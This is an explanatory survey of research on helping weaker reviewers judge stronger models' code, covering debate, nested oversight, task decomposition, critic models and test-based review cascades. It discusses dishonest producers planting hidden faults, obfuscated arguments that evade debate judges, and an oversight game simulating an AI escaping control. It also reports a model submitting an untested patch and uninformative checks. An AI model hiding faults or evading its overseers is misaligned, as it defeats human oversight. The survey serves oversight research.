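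Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 independently written versions of a program failed independently, and rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, reports that each version went through a million tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. In a later study of the 27 versions, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) described each one as extremely reliable by itself, but found that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

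Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Extra versions may still help, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

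Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every version fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure rate of 0.5%, and multiplying the rates predicts that two versions will fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times the prediction. Reviewers can miss the same defects for a similar reason, because some defects are harder to see than others. If the producer inserts a defect deliberately, its location is not random and none of these percentages applies.

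### When nobody can find the faulty step

A reviewer who can't check every part might rely on an opponent to identify a faulty one. In AI debate, two models argue about an answer until their disagreement is narrow enough for a weaker judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the producer defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic then disputes what a library call does. The producer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up which version is installed.

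This works only if the critic can find the fault. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report *Debate update* describes debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, but does not reveal what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no such factor below some number X and that there is none above X. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number, even if the parts are split further.

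Random checks usually miss rare flaws. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such methods can support trust in an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

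Code has one advantage, which is that people can run it. If a test of the whole program fails, the reviewer can reject the program without knowing where the fault is, as with the quick test on RSA-2048. Without such a test, the reviewer may have only a long list of plausible verdicts on units.

A program may be faulty even if each unit is acceptable on its own. For example, a billing program might pass an amount through 20 functions, each of which may round it by up to one cent, when the business tolerates a total error of five cents. Twenty reviewers could each reasonably accept a one-cent error, yet the total could reach 20 cents. The false claim is that 20 acceptable functions make an acceptable program. Barnes and Christiano's rules also counted an argument as flawed if a claim did not follow from its subclaims, and they let debaters dispute that step directly. Divided code review needs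 a similar check on how the verdicts combine, which in this example means multiplying one cent by 20 and comparing the result with the five-cent limit.

### Debate with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low. If it is right about the direction, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the estimator's error. That subclaim becomes the subject of the next round, and in the last round a person judges a claim directly.

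Suppose that one of 10 subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably challenge a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. So a prover that cannot locate its own flaw cannot exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can achieve this on average with not much more computation than the prover uses, as long as each claim has only a few subclaims. Their bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 512 for three and more than 10¹⁸ for 20. A program with 20 units would need to be divided into small groups over several rounds.

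A drawback is that an honest prover can lose with a correct argument, because the estimator can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition called stability. A division is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In their example, two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

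A program that needs every unit to be correct is much less stable. If each of 20 units has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong at once, the program has a 20% chance of being wrong. If all q subclaims must be true, ρ equals q. With d rounds of division, training needs roughly ρᵈ debates before the models get a useful signal, while ordinary recursive debate with random checks needs about qᵈ. For 10 subclaims and three rounds, a ρ of 4 reduces 1,000 debates to 64, but a ρ of 10 gives no reduction.

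To make code more stable, the prover would have to supply overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest enough tests that discounting any one of them would not change the estimator's conclusion that the code works. If three tests support each behaviour and any two are sufficient, a wrong conclusion requires two misleading tests, and ρ falls from 3 to 1.5. A program that needs 20 such behaviours has a ρ of 20 × 1.5 = 30. Redundant tests halve the sensitivity in this case, but it still grows with every behaviour the program needs.

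If the prover can find only an unstable division, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the estimator can still win on average against false claims. They suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that depend precisely on every step and debate for less exact ones. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The theorem concerns average rewards in training. It does not certify any particular program, and only experiments can show whether debate helps a weak reviewer with real code.

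### Chains of overseers

Judgement can also be divided among models of increasing ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, with Elo ratings as in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a particular game starts to rise with its general ability once it is able enough to play, and eventually levels off.

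Every step must succeed, so the overall success rate is calculated by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. Adding steps makes the gap in strength at each step smaller but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the game favours overseers by 400 points and the final opponent is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two models in between, all three steps succeed 56% of the time. If the game doesn't favour the overseer at all, a single step is best.

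Engels and colleagues fitted the ratings in four games and calculated how often the best chain succeeds at a gap of 400 points in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer as judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberately hidden fault in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape control | 9.4% |

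The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

The code game resembles code review only loosely. The overseer read one short program from a programming competition, and the hidden faults were often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues note that their game leaves out real attacks that span several files or depend on how parts interact. Nested oversight divides the gap in ability rather than the program, so the overseer at each step still judges a whole program. Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues say that dependencies between real steps could make errors compound or shrink.

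## Experiments that divide, critique or re-review code for a weaker judge

Researchers have tested whether reviewers do better with divided code by giving them the same program in one piece and in parts, since calculations about error rates cannot show this. They have also tested leaving the program whole and giving the reviewer help, either from a critic who points out possible faults or from a second reviewer.

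### Splitting programs so that people can repair them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, tested whether dividing a program into parts helps people repair it. They took 30 programs that GPT-4, now an old model, had written for programming contests, each of which failed at least one test. Thirty programmers spent 177 hours in total trying to repair them. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems on the practice site LeetCode but rarely the hard ones.

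The programmers received either GPT-4's original program or a version that GPT-4 had rewritten as several functions, each with a description of its subtask. Wen and colleagues checked that both versions gave the same outputs on the test cases, so rewriting a program did not repair it.

They wanted GPT-4 to learn which splits help people, so they needed a way to score a split. Their score, called assistive value, is

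η = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

where q(t) is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for t minutes, and T is the length of the session. This is the area under a graph of the program's quality over time, so quick repairs score higher than slow ones. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and the session lasts 60 minutes. If someone fixes it completely after 10 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. If the same fix takes 40 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 36.

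Wen and colleagues measured this value for various splits and asked the programmers what had helped or hindered them. They then gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse splits as examples in its prompts. GPT-4 used them to criticise an ordinary split, revise it, and choose the most promising revision.

The non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs with these learned splits, compared with 30.0% of the undivided ones. The experts' rate rose from 56.7% to 90%. The non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. The splits helped very little on problems that the non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes anyway.

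Cutting programs into the smallest pieces helped people less than the learned splits did. Wen and colleagues tested this with a rule, based on a standard measure of code complexity, that moved every if-statement and loop into its own function. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the rule produced simpler functions and more of them, 4.5 per program compared with 3.1 for the learned splits.

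Programmers could not tell in advance which splits would help. When three of them compared two splits of the same program, their majority choice was right 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. A team dividing code for its reviewers should therefore measure how well the reviewers do with each kind of split rather than rely on their preferences.

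One of the programs was written for a puzzle about doors that affect each other. The learned split contained functions named `toggle_doors` and `toggle_single_door`. These names made it obvious that the program treated each door separately, so the programmers quickly saw that the whole approach was wrong. Someone who had read only `toggle_single_door` would have had no reason to object, but the programmers could see all the functions, and in this case the division helped them understand the whole program.

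The experiment measured code repair, which is easier to score than a decision to accept or reject code. Every program was wrong, so the experiment could not show how often programmers would reject correct code. The programmers also did not have to decide when a program was finished, because they were told to stop once it passed all the hidden tests. Wen and colleagues did not test misleading programs, whose subtle errors people tend to overlook.

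GPT-4 both wrote the programs and split them. A dishonest producer could choose a split that draws attention away from a fault, and comparing outputs on test cases would not reveal this. A weaker model might be able to do the splitting instead. Wen and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's learned splits, and its splits helped AI judges more than ordinary GPT-4 splits did.

The producer, GPT-4, solved slightly fewer problems when asked to write divided code from the start. It solved 16.7% of 120 APPS problems that way and 18.3% when it wrote programs in its usual way, a difference of two problems.

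### A weaker model as the judge

Wen and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, a weaker model, to judge GPT-4's programs. On APPS, GPT-3.5's "discrimination accuracy" rose from 6.1% for undivided programs to 22.4% for the learned splits. They give no formula for this measure with the results.

The scores more likely measure catch, the share of wrong programs that the judge rejected, than the share of all verdicts that were right. GPT-4 had solved 22 of the 120 problems, so a judge who accepted every program would have been right 18.3% of the time. The other 98 programs were wrong, and 6 and 22 out of 98 are 6.1% and 22.4%. Some of the paper's other scores do not fit this interpretation, so it remains a guess.

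If the guess is right, GPT-3.5 still accepted 76 of the 98 wrong programs after GPT-4 had divided them. Its improvement is also ambiguous, because Wen and colleagues don't report how often it rejected correct programs.

The same splits raised GPT-4's score on its own programs from 10.2% to 42.9%. The stronger judge gained more than the weaker one, so division did not help the weaker judge catch up. But GPT-3.5 with divided programs scored higher than GPT-4 with undivided ones.

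### Reading code one function at a time

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tested a stricter kind of division. Their tool, NLForge, has a language model look for memory errors in C programs, such as using memory after releasing it. The model reads one function at a time, starting with those that call no others, and summarises what each function does to memory and what its callers must ensure. When it reaches a caller, it sees the summaries of the called functions instead of their code. For comparison, the same model reads the whole program at once.

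The procedure resembles the rule for calls in Hoare logic, with summaries in place of contracts. But a language model writes the summaries and judges whether the code is safe, so there is no proof that a summary is true.

The test programs came from a software verification competition. The Juliet programs are small and artificial, and their errors usually follow a recognisable pattern. The data-structure programs require reasoning about linked lists and similar objects. Many of the control-flow programs come from real software and have more complicated paths. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the errors with the whole program first, then with one function at a time.

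| Programs | Model | Missed bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 → 0 | 153 → 96 |
| Juliet | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 → 25 | 307 → 183 |
| Juliet | Qwen3.5 27B | 44 → 31 | 63 → 137 |
| Data structures | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 → 6 | 110 → 206 |
| Data structures | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26 → 65 | 176 → 177 |
| Data structures | Qwen3.5 27B | 130 → 57 | 42 → 139 |
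| Control flow | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 → 0 | 4 → 5 |
| Control flow | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35 → 23 | 7 → 4 |
| Control flow | Qwen3.5 27B | 44 → 9 | 1 → 1 |

Two inconsistencies in the paper affect these numbers. The original table's caption says the Juliet rows are blank because the experiments are still running, but the rows contain figures, which may therefore be provisional. Li and Song also define a positive verdict as a finding that the code is safe, but in their discussion and scoring formula they use the term for a finding that it has a bug. The table above follows the discussion. Under the written definition, the headings "missed bugs" and "false alarms" would be swapped.

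On Juliet, Sonnet wrongly rejected 11.8% of the 814 safe programs, down from 18.8%, and still missed no bugs. Gemini raised fewer false alarms but missed more bugs. The Qwen model, which Li and Song ran in a compressed form, missed fewer bugs but raised more false alarms. On the data-structure programs, Sonnet missed seven fewer bugs but raised 96 more false alarms, while Gemini missed more bugs and raised more false alarms.

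The control-flow programs give the best evidence for division. All three models missed fewer bugs, and false alarms hardly changed. Li and Song suggest that summaries are most useful when the model can't reason about a whole program at once. The false-alarm rates are uncertain, though, because the group contains only 23 safe programs.

An error in one summary can spread through the program. Suppose a function `load` returns a customer's record, or nothing if the customer does not exist, but its summary mentions only the record. Another function, `greet`, calls `load` and reads the customer's name without checking that a record was returned. The model compares `greet` with the summary of `load` and finds no problem. It then writes a summary of `greet` that does not require the customer to exist, so the functions that call `greet` pass as well. Rereading any of these callers would not help,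 because the mistake is in the summary of `load`.

An invented requirement can spread in the same way and cause false alarms. If 30 functions call `load`, one bad summary can affect all 30 verdicts, so their errors are strongly correlated. Li and Song warn that their method can amplify mistakes in this way. With formal contracts, the verifier would reject `load` because its code doesn't meet the contract.

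CPAchecker, a conventional verification tool, gave no wrong answers on the 2,786 tasks in Li and Song's main comparison but left 247 undecided. Sonnet answered all 2,786, with 354 false alarms and four missed bugs. A team could run the conventional tool first and use the model only on programs the tool can't decide.

### Adding a critic

A critic model can direct a reviewer to possible bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on code. They paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who used its comments caught about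 as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A critic may not have to be stronger than the producer. Pan, Phang and colleagues found in *Generate-Feedback-Refine* that weaker models' feedback on code was in some cases as effective as stronger models' feedback. Another approach is to make the producer's work easier to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes prover-verifier games, a 2024 method by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues that trains a model to write solutions that a small model can evaluate. The method is meant to produce readable reasoning, but readable reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion.

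In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge saw the problem, the whole answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

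Elasky and colleagues tested judges on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. They scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for wrong answers and correct answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines catch with precision. A judge that accepts everything scores zero for wrong answers, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed 50%.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in percentage points |
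|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but only one is for code. That gain shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt.

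In the successful code pair, the critic improved the judge's ability to tell good programs from bad. When the judge saw the critic's opening message as well as the answer, its catch rate was 35.0 percentage points higher than with the answer alone, and its over-rejection rate was 1.8 points lower.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairs that failed, the critic was about as good as the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked less when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% under consultancy but 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. In the successful pairs, it was at least 88% in both settings. Both conditions failed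 in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether each matters by itself.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives two examples of the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root. The proposer's program used a weaker test to decide whether a tree was possible, and the judge accepted it after working through the sample inputs. With a critic, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

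In the other example, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed for n = 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge accepted the program, wrongly claiming that the code handled this case separately. The judge had all the information it needed and only had to work through a few lines of code to check.

One message from the critic worked as well as a full debate. For the successful code pair, the judge's macro-F1 was 84.6% with the critic's opening message alone and 83.3% with the later rebuttals added. In all three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict under both conditions at least 94% of the time. This is probably because a good objection to a program can be short, and once the judge knows which input to try, further argument adds little. A short objection can't settle the obfuscated arguments that worry debate theorists, because nobody can point to the faulty step.

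Critics also need a clear specification. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate raised the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers from 30%, when they saw only the answer, to 90%. Elasky and colleagues blame faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. One task asked for a series the length of a date range, including both endpoints. That suggests 10 entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced 10 entries, and the judge accepted it, so the verdict was scored as wrong. A critic and a judge who both reason well can still get such a case wrong, because the description and the test call for different results.

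### Adding a second reviewer

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) asked whether the second reviewer should be a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of code, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each with the same model's help. Reviewers searched for these 150 errors under 10 conditions, in 900 sessions.

In two conditions, Opus reviewed its work in the same session in which it wrote it, in one pass or two. In the other eight, the reviewer was a new Opus session or one of three other models, with or without the request that had led to the work. The scores below are F1 percentages for finding the planted errors.

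| Reviewer | With the original request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 23.8 | 28.6 |

Opus scored 27.1% in its original session and 21.7% on a second pass. Only the second pass differed significantly from a new Opus session without the request, so GPT-5.4's higher scores may be due to chance. Using a different model did not guarantee a better review, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Opus did on its own work.

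Different models found partly different errors. One new Opus session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Opus sessions found 64. But GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer than Opus. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one item because of a failed session. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of an independent reviewer from the benefit of a more capable one.

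The two models' misses were also correlated. In the run behind the main comparison, one reviewer found 56 errors, the other found 64, and together they found 85. If their misses had been independent, they should have found about 96 between them.

For code alone, a new session of Opus, the producer's own model, had a higher F1 (40.7%) than GPT-5.4 with the request (37.2%) or without it (29.8%). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors, but more of its reports were wrong. This is weak evidence for using the same model twice, because the comparison covered only 10 pieces of code and had no significance test.

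The scoring is another reason for doubt, because Song used a program to match the reviewers' reports to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand. A report that named the right line could get credit even if it described the wrong problem, and a report of a real error that had not been planted counted as false. Every item contained planted errors, so the experiment does not measure how often reviewers reject correct code.

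### What division contributed

The repair experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest to showing that division helps people, since the divided and undivided programs behaved the same way on the tests. But GPT-4 added descriptions to the functions when it divided the programs, and those may also have helped. The programs that Wen and colleagues split by rule also had descriptions from GPT-4 and helped less, so the choice of where to split probably matters. Nobody received an undivided program with descriptions, which would have shown how much the descriptions help on their own.

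Li and Song provide the fairest comparison for judgements of correctness, because the same model read the same programs in both conditions. Across their nine comparisons, reading one function at a time reduced missed bugs by 85, from 301 to 216, and raised false alarms by 85, from 863 to 948. The catch rate rose from about 92% to 94% and the over-rejection rate from about 22% to 24%, roughly as expected if the models had just become slightly more likely to call any program buggy. The improvement on the control-flow programs was real, but that group is too small to change the total much.

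Critique produced a clearer gain for one pair of models. Elasky and colleagues repeated their successful code experiment with the larger Qwen model as the judge, and with a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to be sceptical. The table gives the macro-F1 scores in percent.

| Judge | Prompt | Answer only | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 66.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 84.7 |
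| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 84.6 |

With the sceptical prompt, replacing the weak judge with the stronger one gained 14.0 points, and giving the weak judge a critique gained 18.5. With the simpler prompt, the gains were 4.2 and 10.1 points. Using a stronger judge can therefore achieve a good part of the gain from a critique, although how much depends on the prompt. Some of the critique's apparent benefit arose because the sceptical prompt made the unaided weak judge worse.

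A critique also lets the weak judge rely on the stronger model's judgement. In the successful pairs, judges with a critique scored within three points of the critic. This works well if the critic is honest and competent. But the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the code, so a judge who relies on it may accept errors that both copies overlook.

None of these experiments combined division with critique, so we don't know whether using both helps more than using either alone. In most of them, the reviewer could also read the whole program or document. Only Li and Song required models to judge code one function at a time. Their setup is the closest to the proposed remedy for programs too large to read, and its results were mixed.

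## Experiments that give the weaker reviewer test results

A critic's objection helps a weak judge only if the judge can check it. Using a test result takes less judgement, because a computer produces it by running the code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much better weak reviewers do with test results. They call a disputed claim about code groundable if an independent check can settle it.

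### Patches that leave something out

Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 work on issues (bug reports and feature requests) from ten open-source Python projects. The issues came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that pairs each issue with tests from the project's developers. An older or smaller model then reviewed each attempt and answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". The developers' tests determined which answer was right.

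Of the 154 attempts, 101 were defective. In 76 of these, the patch left out required behaviour. Nine broke something that had worked before, and 16 changed no code. Omissions may be common because an issue written in ordinary language can imply several cases, and a patch that handles the obvious one looks finished. GPT-5.4 also had only 12 turns to read, edit and test, which probably left more work incomplete than in ordinary use.

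One issue concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Its `isnull` option checks whether a database field is empty, and it should reject any value other than `True` or `False`. GPT-5.4 added an error for values `not in (True, False)`, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepts 1. To someone reading the patch, the condition looks sensible and is in the right place. The patch included a new test that expected an error for the value 1. Running that test would have exposed the fault, but GPT-5.4 never got it to run and submitted the patch anyway.

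### Three kinds of evidence

Testimony comes from the producer and includes its summary, its log of steps and the test output it reports. Structured evidence is notes that a program compiles about the patch, such as warnings about possible gaps, without checking their accuracy. Grounded evidence comes from a check run independently of the producer, such as a test or a static analysis, which examines code without running it. A proof checked by a verifier would also qualify.

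Guo and colleagues designed their method using 32 of the attempts, all for Django. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, saw only the patches, it accepted all nine that had omissions. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects from the patch alone. Even with the full log of the producer's work, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of omissions.

Structured notes helped reviewers catch more defective patches, but also made them suspicious of correct ones. With the notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in the design set and 86% of the correct ones. The notes on one correct patch to a PHP tool included warnings that the patch changed test files and that nothing proved the issue was fixed, which could be said of almost any patch.

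A specific note can help a reviewer a great deal if it is right. Guo and colleagues removed one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what was missing. Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find the defect before they could write the note.

The reviewers then used either structured notes or the official test results to judge the other 122 attempts, 90 of which were defective. Each pair of percentages below gives the rate with notes first, then with test results.

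| Reviewer | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 → 98 | 75 → 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69 → 96 | 66 → 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43 → 91 | 44 → 47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51 → 100 | 41 → 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 → 90 | 19 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 → 100 | 62 → 0 |

When reviewers had only the notes, none had a catch rate more than 10 points above its over-rejection rate, so their decisions gave little information about whether the code was correct. Larger reviewers were not consistently better.

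The official tests also define the right answer, which explains the perfect scores. Someone who could not read code would score 100% by copying the test result. The experiment therefore shows that most weak reviewers can use a decisive result, but not that they can judge code.

Official tests can also miss defects. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, an expert judged 8 of 100 patches incomplete although they had passed the tests, so a reviewer who copied the test results would have accepted them.

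Qwen-2.5-72B was the exception. It caught more of the incorrect patches but still rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Guo and colleagues examined 198 wrongful rejections from follow-up runs with this model and the smaller Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. In 173 of them, the model's stated reason contradicted the evidence it cited. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B quoted the lines reporting that the official tests had passed, then concluded that they had failed. Explicitly instructing the models to treat the official results as decisive did not fix this. Guo and colleagues recommend that a program act directly on a decisive result, so that no small model has to interpret it.

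### Reviewing without the official tests

A new issue usually has no official tests when a team receives a patch for it, so Guo and colleagues built a cascade, a sequence of checks that stops as soon as one gives a decision.

1. If the patch changes no code, reject it.
2. Run a static check. If the patch itself causes an error, for example by using a name that nothing defines, reject it. Ignore errors that were there before.
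3. Have another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a test from the issue and the patch, with up to three attempts. Run the test on the unpatched code. Unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing, discard it and go to step 4. Otherwise run it on the patched code, and accept the patch if the test passes or reject it if the test fails.
4. Ask Llama-3.1-8B for five votes and follow the majority. If the outcome is "uncertain", make no decision.

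The rule that a test must first fail on the unpatched code removes a common kind of test, one that would pass whether or not the patch worked. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of a bug in how a program formats dates for different countries. A test that checks only whether the output is text passes both before and after the repair.

Xu and Wu had GPT-5.6 Sol repair bugs in 110 tasks, and reran its checks on the original buggy code. Of the passing checks that they could compare, 46% also passed on the buggy code, so they carried no information about the bug. In 23.8% of the runs without feedback, the model submitted a patch whose only passing checks were of this kind. When Xu and Wu told the model that its test also passed on the buggy code, the share of such runs was 7.8 percentage points lower than when they gave it a general reminder to reconsider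 the evidence. The feedback did not detectably change how many bugs the model repaired.

The cascade judged 121 of the held-out GPT-5.4 attempts, with a catch rate of 76% and an over-rejection rate of 66%. On 59 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 80% and 67%. The reported rates for GPT-5.4 imply the following counts.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 defective attempts | 68 | 15 | 6 |
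| 32 correct attempts | 21 | 4 | 7 |

Only 4 of the 19 accepted patches (21%) were correct, compared with 26% of all attempts, so a user would have learned nothing useful from the cascade's approval. A third of its decisions were wrong, while rejecting every attempt would have been wrong only 26% of the time. Guo and colleagues call the cascade a stress test rather than a reliable reviewer.

Most of the errors arose in step 4. The automatic checks decided only 36 attempts, and the other 85 went to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections. More capable reviewers might do better at this step, but a small trial gave only limited support for this. Guo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read, search and run code for 40 of the attempts. It decided 55% of them and was wrong in 36% of its decisions, while the cascade was wrong in 46% of its decisions on the same 40. GPT-4.1 used its tools less than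 once per attempt on average, so the trial is weak evidence of how a reviewer that investigates thoroughly would perform.

Better tests would leave fewer cases for step 4, but they are hard to produce. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses generated tests to help repair code. It counts tests as correct if they fail on the buggy code and pass on the developers' fix, and if tests of existing behaviour pass throughout. By that standard, simply asking a model for tests produced correct ones 13% of the time, while the system's own method did so between 23% and 46% of the time.

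False rejections will matter more if producers improve. GPT-5.4 already has stronger successors, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If only 100 of 1,000 patches were defective and the cascade's rates stayed the same, it would reject 76 defective patches and 594 correct ones.

### What a pass and a failure each show

Rejecting a patch when a generated test failed was right 82% of the time, but accepting a patch when the test passed was right only 30% of the time. A correct patch must meet every requirement, and one test usually checks only a few. A valid test that fails therefore shows that at least one requirement is unmet, while a patch that passes may still fail requirements the test doesn't check.

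For another Django issue, the generated test failed on the old code and passed on the patch, but the patch failed the official tests. The generated test covered only part of the required behaviour. *Decided or Open?* (2026), a comparison of program repair techniques, follows the same logic by marking a patch as wrong if it fails a valid test and "unknown" if it passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that a patch may also pass the new test but break something elsewhere, which only tests of the existing behaviour can reveal.

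A failed test proves that code is wrong only if the test checks nothing beyond the requirements. One generated test in the cascade failed on both GPT-5.4's patch and the developers' own fix because it checked for more than the issue required.

The figures of 82% and 30% also come from only about 21 decisions based on generated tests, because about 15 of the 36 automatic decisions concerned attempts that changed no code. The reported totals are consistent with 9 correct rejections out of 11 and 3 correct acceptances out of 10. About 70% of the attempts that changed code were defective, so a failed test raised the chance of a defect from 70% to 82%, while a passed test left the chance of a correct patch unchanged at 30%.

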